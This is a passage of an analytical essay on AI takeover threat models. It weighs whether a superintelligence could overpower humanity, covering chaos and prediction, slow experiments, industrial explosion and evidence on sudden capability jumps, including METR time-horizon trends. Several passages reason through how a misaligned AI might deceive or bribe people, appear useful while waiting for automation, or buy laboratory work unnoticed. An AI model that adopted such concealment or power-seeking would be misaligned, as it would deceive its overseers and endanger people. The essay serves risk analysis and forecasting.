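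Hoel reports no test of the 30-second claim, but the reasoning behind it is sound. In a game like this, players use what they produce to produce more. Suppose each side's economy doubles every minute. A player who starts 30 seconds early then has 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as much as the opponent from then on, and can attack while that lead lasts. Now suppose the AI manages its economy slightly better and doubles it every 54 seconds. It draws level after 270 seconds. Whether the head start decides the game therefore depends on whether the human attacks within the first four and a half minutes.

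This makes Hoel's argument about the real world weaker than it looks. Humanity does have an immense head start, but it has to use it to win. In StarCraft, everyone knows from the first second that there is an enemy on the map, so the human bases in Hoel's picture attack the lone worker on sight, whereas real companies and governments would mostly be hiring the AI. One of Hoel's readers makes this point in a comment on the essay, saying that people are more likely to hand control to an AI than to face one that escapes from an underground box and raises an army.

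Hoel's stronger claim is that intelligence matters less as games become more complicated, whereas MIRI expects the real world's extra options to favour a clever attacker. Noughts and crosses supports MIRI's view, since it has so few moves that an adult can avoid losing to even the most brilliant opponent. But the consequences of each move are often harder to foresee in a larger game, and Hoel relies on this when he asks how an AI could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather.

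### What nobody can predict

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that, because of chaos, even unlimited thinking would make a planner only slightly better at some tasks. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially with time. Weather is a standard example. Simulations of it are useful for several days, but after about ten, a forecaster does better by looking up the usual weather for that place and time of year.

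Pinball shows how the ceiling arises. Picture a ball bouncing between round bumpers without friction. Each bumper has radius *R*, and the gap between them is *L*. If the ball arrives a tiny distance *d* off its expected line, it strikes the curved surface at a slightly different point, and its direction after the bounce is out by at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time it has crossed the gap, it is off course by at least

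(2*L*/*R*) × *d*.

For bumpers with a radius of 2 centimetres and a gap of 5 centimetres, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every collision.

Suppose a player could place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 collisions the uncertainty would be 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so the player couldn't say whether the ball would hit the next one or miss it. Better instruments help surprisingly little. The number of extra collisions *n* that a thousandfold improvement in measurement buys is the solution of

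5ⁿ = 1000, so *n* = log 1000 ÷ log 5 ≈ 4.3.

A planner who measures a thousand times more precisely can predict about four more collisions, and one who measures a million times more precisely can predict between eight and nine more.

Heninger and Johnson think chaos may limit how well people can be predicted. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. Nobody knows whether the whole brain does, but if so, even a superintelligence couldn't always foresee how somebody would respond, and would find it harder to gain precise, lasting control over them. That might protect people from elaborate manipulation over months. It would do less against ordinary fraud, since a fraudster can write to a thousand people without knowing which ten will reply. Heninger and Johnson say the overall statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when the details aren't.

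The usual reply is that controlling something doesn't require predicting it far ahead. Good pinball players can avoid calculating a dozen bounces by trapping the ball on a flipper, aiming it up a ramp that scores points and returns it, and keeping it away from the bumpers when they can. Engineers hold turbulent plasma inside experimental fusion reactors by measuring and correcting it many times a second. An intelligent planner would look for parts of the world that are as predictable as the ramp, and for plans that don't depend on things it can't predict, such as the weather. But constant correction requires sensors and ways to act quickly, and an AI at the start of a takeover might have few of either.

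People face the same chaos, yet they have built cities and won wars without knowing next month's weather, so unpredictability doesn't make large plans impossible. An AI would have to foresee more than its opponents do, but it wouldn't have to foresee everything.

This second reply is correct, but it doesn't restore the near certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares claim. Where nobody can predict what will happen, a brilliant planner does about as well as a mediocre one, so chaos removes part of the AI's advantage even though it affects both sides. Some risk also remains however clever the planner is. If a plan has a one in ten chance of being ruined by an unforeseeable accident, it works at most 90 percent of the time. A superintelligence would look for plans that survive accidents, but whether it could find one that also defeats humanity depends on facts about the world that chaos theory doesn't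 supply.

### From the board to the world

The odds games fit a simple extension of the Elo formula. If *S* is the stronger side's lead in skill and *H* is the value of the weaker side's extra resources, both in rating points, the stronger side's expected score is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(*S* − *H*)/400)).

When titotal played against Stockfish and had an extra queen, *S* was about 2,450 and *H* about 2,800, and Stockfish scored around 10 percent. The claim that a superintelligence would almost surely win a conflict over the world implies that *S* would exceed *H* by about 800 points, but nobody knows the value of either in such a conflict.

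Chess gives little help in guessing them, because *H* varies even there. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth around a thousand rating points to an International Master (the title below grandmaster). Kaufman, rated about 2400, breaks even at knight odds with students rated about 1800, which makes the knight worth 600 points to them. Between eight-year-olds it is worth perhaps 50, since both will lose several pieces by accident anyway. Leela's developers compare handicaps at roughly 70 points per pawn's worth of material, which would make a queen worth only about 630. Extra resources are worth most to players who know how to use them. Humanity's lead in factories and armies would likewise count for much less if governments squabbled or failed to notice what was happening.

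titotal is careful about how far his experiment reaches. He expects the human side would need far more than 30 percent extra, since generals have often beaten larger armies, and he lists features of the real world that favour the more intelligent side, among them secrecy, new technology and betrayal. A chess player can't bribe the opponent's bishop. An AI could pay people to work for it, or deceive them into doing so, and each recruit would move from one side of the board to the other. Speed counts for more outside chess as well. In chess the players take turns, so a program that thinks 10,000 times faster still gets one move for each of its opponent's. In a real conflict it could make many moves before anyone replied.

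titotal argues that the AI's starting position could be far worse than any chess handicap. It might depend on people for electricity and hardware while every army on Earth opposed it, and intelligence would be little help against a missile already on its way to its data centre. This is persuasive if people discover the takeover attempt in time. Another commenter on his post replies that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence. If discovery depends on outwitting the AI, its greater intelligence helps it most before the fighting starts. But if routine checks or a blunder by an earlier, weaker system could alert people, their greater resources might matter.

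Every odds game also begins with a handicap that both players accept. Leela can't put its queen back, move twice or decline to play. An AI not bound by such rules could try to improve its position first, or wait for better odds.

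## Turning better thinking into physical power

An AI that wanted better odds would have to plan for its own upkeep. It runs on chips in a data centre, and people operate the power stations, repair the cooling and staff the factories that make the chips. If everybody died tomorrow, most of the electricity supply would probably fail within days or weeks, and the AI would stop running. An AI with any long-term goal would therefore need to be able to manage without people before it could safely kill them.

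Takeover without extinction is easier in this respect. An AI could keep the workforce and rule it through threats, payment or deceit, as human conquerors generally have. But the people it ruled would still run its power supply, so the AI would be safer once machines it controlled could do their jobs. In Kraus's summary of the Sable story, self-copying microscopic factories eventually provide such machines. Turning the idea of such a factory into a working one takes data, experiments, materials, equipment and time.

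### Slow experiments

Clara Collier, answering critics of her review, doubts that a lack of intelligence is what holds such projects back. She finds it very plausible that the bioengineering in MIRI's scenarios would fail because the necessary data don't exist or computer simulations aren't accurate enough. The biologists she asked were all extremely sceptical that anyone could do it without many rounds of experiments, which would take a long time to set up. She grants that they may be wrong, but objects to the book's treating the matter as settled. She expects a wide range of capability in which AIs outdo human experts but still can't take over on their own.

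The same difficulty arises outside biology. A discussion in the newsletter Understanding AI uses the example of a rocket. A million fast-thinking AIs could design one much sooner than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their online supplement, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip in which two hours go on riding a horse to the shop and back. Replacing the horse with a car ten times as fast speeds up the trip by a factor of

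3 ÷ (1 + 2/10) = 2.5.

Thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. Similarly, if a shopping trip takes two hours of driving and one hour in the shop, even an infinitely fast car would make the trip only three times as fast, because the hour in the shop remains.

They answer that intelligence can shorten the physical work too. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of work, each with two months of thinking and one month in the laboratory, for a total of 30 months. If an AI thinks 10,000 times faster than a human, the thinking takes almost no time, but the laboratory work still takes ten months. If the AI also designs experiments so informative that two rounds are enough, and finds a way to run each in half the time, the project takes one month. So the disagreement is about how many rounds an AI could skip and how much it could speed up the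 rest.

Kraus quotes four methods from the book. The AI would use advanced simulations, learn all it could from existing observations, build in wide margins for whatever remained uncertain, and use its earliest experiments to make faster laboratories and tools. He thinks these methods could save a lot of time, but that self-replicating factories might still be very hard to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

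Simulation looks promising because physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary chemistry, but exact calculations quickly become too large. An exact description of *n* interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Scientists therefore use approximations, and they need experiments to find out where the approximations fail. An AI might discover better shortcuts, as Google DeepMind's protein-folding system did. But that system was trained on well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and no comparable data exist for machines that haven't been invented.

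Wide margins work when the designer knows roughly what could go wrong. An engineer unsure of a beam's strength, for example, can make it three times as thick. The method fails when the designer has missed a mechanism of failure. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State could bear the steady pressure of much stronger winds than the one that destroyed it in 1940, but its designers hadn't foreseen that the wind would make it twist.

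Building faster laboratories is more likely to work than the other methods, because an AI could use each improved tool to make the next. But it would have to make the first improved tools with existing equipment, at roughly the speed people work today.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky made a famously strong claim about how much a superintelligence could learn from data it already has. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of video. It might still favor Newton's theory at that point, but it would be actively considering Einstein's. It might need only one frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

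titotal, who is a computational physicist as well as an amateur chess player, thinks this is wrong or at least misleading. Newton's theory already says that all masses attract one another, yet two falling apples show no sign of it. Take two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart. The force between them is

F = G*m*² ÷ *r*² = (6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on it, each apple would move about a billionth of a metre. (titotal gives a smaller figure because of an arithmetic error.) He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes an apple with 0.02 newtons, several billion times the force of the attraction between the apples. A webcam can't detect that attraction, and more frames of the same scene wouldn't help much. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational force between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls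 of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

General relativity is harder to detect. One of the main clues was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers found through long, careful observation. The pictures of an apple and some grass in titotal's essay are also computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that inferred either theory from the pictures would be wrong about the world they show.

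Yudkowsky can fairly reply that he only claimed the AI would consider general relativity. The theory takes few symbols to write down, so a mind that worked through all the short theories would come across it. But to act on a theory, the AI has to know that it is true, which is harder than listing it and requires observations that would come out differently if it were false.

A real AI wouldn't face this puzzle, since it could read a physics textbook, and titotal agrees that it would be far less constrained than the AI in the story. It would still face the same problem with questions no textbook answers, such as how a new molecule behaves inside a living cell. The internet contains an enormous amount of information, but a better reader won't find measurements there that nobody has made.

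### Mathematics and the laboratory

AI's recent record suggests that the pace of discovery depends heavily on how quickly results can be checked. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes AI agents solving several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems a month, including some that had been open for decades. It adds that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where verification is relatively fast. A computer can check a formal proof without a physical experiment, and a failed attempt wastes little. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes slower gains in biology to the field's dependence on work in real laboratories.

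Protein design lies somewhere between the two. An AI can design a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target as many medicines do, but a laboratory has to make and test it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its models could design proteins using reasoning and code. According to *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Protein Structures Independently* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, 35 of 322 new designs (about 11 percent) bound their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test.

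| Task | Designs tested | Bound | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New binders: GPT-6.2, with help from specialised models | 322 | 35 | 11% |
| New binders: Claude, operating specialised models | 1,320 | 354 | 27% |
| Redesigned binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies): GPT-6 | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies: GPT-6 | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The models did much better at altering proteins that already worked than at inventing new ones. The 11 percent is below the 19 percent that the specialised program RFdiffusion achieved in its original paper, but within the 10 to 15 percent range that Anthropic calls typical today. Biohub, a research organisation, reports 36 to 88 percent for small binders designed with its own specialised model. The targets differed, so these figures don't give a reliable ranking.

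Even an 11 percent success rate is useful when tests are cheap. If each design had an independent 11 percent chance of working, 20 designs would give about a 90 percent chance of at least one binder. But failures aren't independent. Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, yet none of its 90 designs for the last one, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, was a confirmed binder. If every design had had Claude's average chance of success, 90 failures in a row would have been less likely than one in a trillion. Something about that target made all of them fail, so more designs of the same kind might not have helped.

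The timing supports Collier's side. Claude designed its proteins in sessions of 24 or 48 hours. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* says the company tested 1,260 of them in less than three weeks. If the design takes two days and the testing takes twenty, an AI that designed proteins instantly would shorten the cycle by only 9 percent. But three weeks is quick for so many tests, and Anthropic didn't need to own the laboratory. Adaptyv, the other company that tested Claude's designs, runs an automated one for paying customers, so an AI with money could buy some kinds of experiment without building anything.

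A binder is also a long way from a medicine, let alone a self-replicating factory. According to Biohub, developing a single candidate ready for preclinical work typically takes three to four years. If a machine has ten new parts, each with a 27 percent chance of working, getting them all to work takes about 37 attempts when the parts can be tested separately, but roughly 500,000 when only the finished machine can be tested, because all ten have to work at once. If each part had a 99 percent chance, the finished machine would have about a 90 percent chance of working on the first attempt. Better design can therefore replace experiments, but for complicated machines it has to be far more reliable than today's protein design.

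### A century in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that these bottlenecks may matter less if the amount of thinking grows enough. They define a technology explosion as a large and sustained increase in the rate of technological progress, perhaps enough to fit a century of progress into ten years. At that pace, the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

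They begin by estimating that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that efficiency gains let the same hardware run about ten times as many copies as the year before. Together these multiply AI research effort by 25 each year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. Once AI contributes as much as human researchers, total research effort would start growing at closer to AI's rate.

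Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers find the easy discoveries first and people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires total effort to grow about 600-fold, or roughly one doubling a year. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, even without a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software.

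MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of the progress could come from mathematics, computer science and other fields that need little laboratory work. In the remaining fields, AIs could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most useful experiments, and investors would have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories and robots. To allow for the physical obstacles, they round the required growth up to a thousandfold and then multiply it by ten. The growth in their conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger than that, and they conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

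The large surplus makes the argument look safer than it is. The factor of ten is an assumption that nobody has measured. If progress in some field requires a fixed amount of laboratory work, extra thinking adds nothing once the laboratories are full, however large the surplus. Averaging over fields also supports the argument less for takeover than for progress in general, because an AI that needs a new manufacturing process can't use a century's worth of progress in mathematics instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

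But people would struggle to keep up even with uneven progress, because their thinking and institutions wouldn't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last hundred years of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. An AI that needed several years to prepare could still move faster than the governments trying to understand it.

### Factories that build factories

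An AI would depend on people for as long as they did the physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to change through an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories produce more robots and factories. Today, extra machines eventually stop raising output because there aren't enough workers to operate them. If AI and capable robots could replace nearly all skilled labour, industry could keep doubling without waiting for more people.

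They think growth would start fairly gradually, since people would have to help build the first capable robots. In 2025 they judged general-purpose robots to be about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person". Later, output might double every few years or even months, judging by how quickly existing factories can produce equipment. They suggest growth might peak at a doubling every few days or weeks, because living things copy themselves much faster than factories produce equipment. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss three phases: AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and finally factories build things with atomic precision. The later phases are much more speculative than the first.

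How quickly industrial capacity doubles matters a great deal to an AI that starts small. Suppose it controls one millionth of the world's industrial capacity. It needs 20 doublings to match what the whole world has now, since 2²⁰ is about a million. That takes 20 years if capacity doubles annually, 20 months if monthly and less than five months if weekly. Catching up would take longer if everyone else's industry were growing too. The AI's growth would also be hard to hide, because mines, power stations and factories take up a lot of space.

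It would be a long time before shortages of energy or raw materials stopped this growth. Humanity's energy use equals roughly 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2 percent of the oceans would provide a hundred times as much energy as people use now. They also think people have used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper, aluminium and silicon. Local opposition, planning laws and the time it takes to open a mine could slow the expansion, but they aren't physical limits.

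An AI planning a takeover would therefore have good reason to stay useful. Companies would be automating power stations, chip factories and laboratories anyway because it was profitable, and the AI would need people for fewer jobs as they did so. A takeover attempt today might cut off the AI's own electricity, a risk it might avoid by waiting for automation. An AI that was waiting could look just like one with no such plan, so the delay would protect people only if they used it to find out which kind of AI they had.

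This makes the experiments objection strong against the claim that a superintelligence would almost certainly win quickly in today's economy. The objection is much weaker if people keep running a misaligned superintelligence for decades, because bottlenecks slow research and construction without permanently limiting them. Governments could insist that people keep physical control of electricity and chip production even when machines could do the work more cheaply. That would slow their growth, and they would have to hope that their rivals did the same.

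## Whether capability jumps: the reasons to expect it and the record so far

Slow experiments and slow construction would give people some time after a superintelligence exists. Unless capability jumps, they would also get to practise beforehand on AIs that are almost as capable. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) thinks a takeover could happen without a sudden jump in anything, though she considers that less likely. She was collecting arguments for expecting such a jump and hadn't found any very compelling.

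### Small causes, large effects

Nuclear fission is a good example of a gradual cause with an abrupt effect. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each one in this generation, so *n* generations multiply the number of neutrons by *k*ⁿ. After 1,000 generations,

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, and 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000.

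At 0.99 the reaction dies out, and at 1.01 it runs away. A 2 percent difference in *k* changes the result by a factor of almost 500 million. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the neutrons are the same on both sides of the threshold, and the only change is a little more uranium.

Yudkowsky and Soares infer that steady progress in AI could have equally sudden results. That is possible, but the nuclear example doesn't show that intelligence has anything like a multiplication factor. Some thresholds can also be predicted. The team that built the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, counted neutrons as the pile grew and worked out in advance roughly which layer would make the reaction sustain itself. They could do this because they had a theory of chain reactions. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so nobody can tell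 how near AI is to a threshold, as Yudkowsky and Soares stress. This is more a reason to be unsure about a jump than to expect one.

The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, when an aeroplane first carried enough fuel to make the trip without stopping. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but ships had kept the record because no aeroplane had the range. The first non-stop flight averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden advances in older technologies, counts the jump as 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Anyone who charted the range of aeroplanes, rather than only the speed of ships, could have seen it coming.

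The best evidence that intelligence has thresholds is the difference between people and chimpanzees. Their brains have the same main parts, though the human brain is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet humans have been to the Moon while chimpanzees make simple tools. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if gradual growth could lead to such a large jump in ability in humans, it probably can in AIs too.

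Paul Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and a slight talent for engineering did little for a chimpanzee's chances of either. If evolution had selected for technological skill, animals with chimpanzee-sized brains might have become mediocre engineers, and the step up to humans would have looked much smaller. AI companies do aim at science, programming and other skills that make people powerful, so they should build AI that is mediocre at these skills before they build AI that excels at them. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of the arguments about artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board), makes the same objection. It adds that humans may owe their success less to individual brainpower than to language, which lets groups build up knowledge.

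The reply is convincing for abilities that developers aim for, but less so for others. A company has no reason to train its models to carry out long secret plans against opposition. That ability might still emerge as a by-product of skill at planning and programming, much as engineering did in humans, and it could rise abruptly while the abilities the company measures improve steadily.

Size alone looks less likely to produce a jump. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that making a model three or four times larger might be enough, though they say it might not be. By their figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-4, according to an unofficial estimate, had about 1.8 trillion. That 1,200-fold increase took about four years and is equivalent to repeating the proportional increase from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's between five and six times. The models got much better,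 but none pulled as far ahead of its predecessor as humans did of other apes. The comparison is loose because parameters aren't neurons.

### The last missing piece

AI capability might also jump when developers supply the one ability an AI still lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares mention long-term memory and the ability to keep learning. Suppose an AI working alone is only as good as its weakest necessary ability. If its planning, programming and persuasion all rate 90 out of 100 and its memory rates 20, it performs at 20. A better memory alone could then take it to 90, because its other abilities had already improved.

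People soften this effect in ordinary business by filling the gap themselves. An AI that can't remember last week can rely on a coworker's memory or keep notes in a file, so it becomes useful well before the last piece arrives. AI Impacts similarly argues that a new technology can usually assist workers before it replaces them. But an AI that wanted to take over couldn't openly ask its employer to make up for its weaknesses. The last piece might therefore change what it could do alone much more than what it could do with help.

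The ease of copying software doesn't create a jump by itself. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI workers would be a shock if they appeared in a world that had nothing like them. AI Impacts compares the situation to a new audio player, which can spread to every computer at once but only replaces a slightly worse one. If last year's model was nearly as good and just as widely copied, the new copies add only a modest improvement.

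Bostrom's general argument for a fast takeoff uses a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Bostrom modelled the speed of an AI's improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. He argued that recalcitrance might be low around human level, which would make progress fast. The objection is that this is circular, because recalcitrance is just effort divided by progress, so calling it low only means that a given effort will produce a lot of progress. Nobody can measure it beforehand and use it to predict the speed.

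The objection works against the formula, but Bostrom also gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance. An AI that learned to read might suddenly absorb whole libraries, there might be a lot of spare hardware for it to use, or researchers might be just one insight away from a large advance. The first has mostly happened already, because language models had read much of the internet long before they could match people at most work. Spare hardware is less likely when companies are buying all the chips they can. As AI Impacts argues, if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers should have used it before reaching human level. The possibility of a missing insight is harder to dismiss.

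### A new method on one graphics card

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, bases his case for a jump in capability on the discovery of a different learning algorithm. He doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent. He expects the new algorithm to get there, and offers the human cortex as proof that one exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers. In his view it starts out random and learns nearly everything, using a design simple enough to fit in our genome. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design.

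Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train such an AI to human level from scratch. Getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence might then take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years of calendar time. At the fast end of his range, a single training run produces both, perhaps within a week. None of his estimates depend on AI that improves AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, allows millions of person-years for the same progress.

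Byrnes thinks the last stretch would be short because of how the new AI would learn. Language models imitate human text, which makes them useful early but, he believes, limits them to roughly what people already know. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for Go and chess, learned with no human games. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled player, but very little more to take it far beyond that. Byrnes expects the new method to follow the same pattern. It would attract little attention or money until it could do something language models can't, and by then it would be nearly finished.

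Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that a weaker version would come first. Language models also have a simple core, which he thinks a 30-page guide could explain, but they still took many years of work. Early versions of a new method might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain, but companies would still run them on enormous clusters of chips, perhaps combined with language models. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

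Greenblatt also disputes the lesson from Go. He estimates that AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations of human Go skill for every tenfold increase in computing. Going from a skilled player to one far above the world champion, a gap of about 5.5 standard deviations, would have taken roughly 30 to 300 times as much. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. At that rate the same gap would need

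10^(5.5 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 40,000

times as much computing, unless better algorithms did part of the work.

Byrnes's AI would need little compute, which helps Greenblatt's argument. If the finished method runs on one card, a version 10,000 times less efficient runs on 10,000 cards, and several companies have far more than that. They would miss it only if the crude version did nothing that language models couldn't already do. Evolution offers some evidence that the crude version would do something useful, because evolution could keep only parts that helped straight away. But researchers who copy the brain needn't add its parts in evolution's order, so their version may not work until the last part is in, as can happen when someone copies a steam engine piece by piece.

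Greenblatt expects the transition to take six months to a few years, possibly longer, which overlaps with Byrnes's range. They disagree more about the intermediate systems. Greenblatt expects systems that companies use and researchers can study along the way, while Byrnes expects almost none. Byrnes concedes that in technologies with huge profit potential, sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made years earlier are rare. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

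### How often older technologies jumped

To find out how rare such breakthroughs are, AI Impacts looked for inventions that might have been sudden, chose measures for each, and extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential. It then calculated how many years early each advance came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units, had been rising by two a year, and reached 800 five years later. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken 100 years, so the advance is a jump of 95 years.

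They called a jump of more than ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. They also judged by eye whether the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point really departed from it, and called the jumps that passed this check robust.

Of the 38 trends the researchers studied, 20 had at least one substantial jump. There were 88 such jumps in all, but only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events and affected 12 of the trends. One event was the 1987 discovery of a ceramic that superconducts at a far higher temperature than earlier materials. It was 140 years ahead of the trend, and progress then sped up from about 0.4 degrees a year to 5.7.

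The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures, including the 12 trends out of 38 (32 percent), as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The two AI trends they studied, chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition accuracy around 2012, had no jump of more than ten years.

The type of measurement made a big difference.

| What the trend measured | Trends | Trends with a large jump |
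|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 11 |
| A technical feature, such as the brightness of a light | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 1 |

An engineer with enough money can build one very large ship, but improving shipping overall requires many advances together. General capability in AI seems closer to the third row, which is mildly reassuring. Six trends is a very small sample, though. Even if a third of all such trends contained a large jump, a sample of six would still have none about 9 percent of the time.

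Turning these counts into a probability for AI is harder than it looks. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, which suggests about a 1 percent chance over a decade. But 1.4 percent of new data points were large, robust jumps, and AI models set records several times a year. Fifty records in a decade would give

1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 51 percent.

Neither figure deserves much trust. The gap between them shows how much depends on whether one counts by years or by records.

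Measuring jumps in years of progress can also understate their importance when a trend is already fast. If the length of task an AI can handle doubles every seven months, ten years' progress multiplies it by about 140,000. A model that leapt two years ahead would handle tasks roughly eleven times longer than expected. AI Impacts wouldn't count that as even a moderate jump, but it could leave rivals and regulators badly behind. AI Impacts isn't convinced by any of the arguments it has seen for a large jump in AI, though it calls the question open, and much smaller jumps could matter for takeover.

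### Longer and longer tasks

The seven-month figure comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR mostly pays experts to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the time humans take. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take humans two hours, however long the agent itself works.

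METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates show faster growth. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gives separate figures for 2024 and 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes METR's revised estimates.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
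|---|---|---|
| METR's original trend, from 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt, for 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt, for 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Recent models, after METR revised its tasks | about 110 days | 10 times |

Capability growth has sped up without an obvious jump. Greenblatt had thought very fast progress in 2025 was quite possible, because companies were spending far more on training. He saw faster improvement, but no very large jumps.

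One step early in 2026 looks more dramatic. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In January she had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she found that guess much too conservative. Going from five hours to 12 takes 1.26 doublings, or nearly nine months on the original trend. It took two and a half, so by AI Impacts' method the jump is a little over six months. With a doubling time of 110 days, the jump is about two months. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the roughly 6.4 hours expected on the original trend, so there may have been no jump.

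A real jump in capability would now be difficult to distinguish from fast, steady growth, because METR has been running out of hard tasks. Since May 2026 it has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability, though the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. By November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

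Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the growth rate of AI time horizons less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those estimates, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in them could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although the two steps look the same size on METR's chart.

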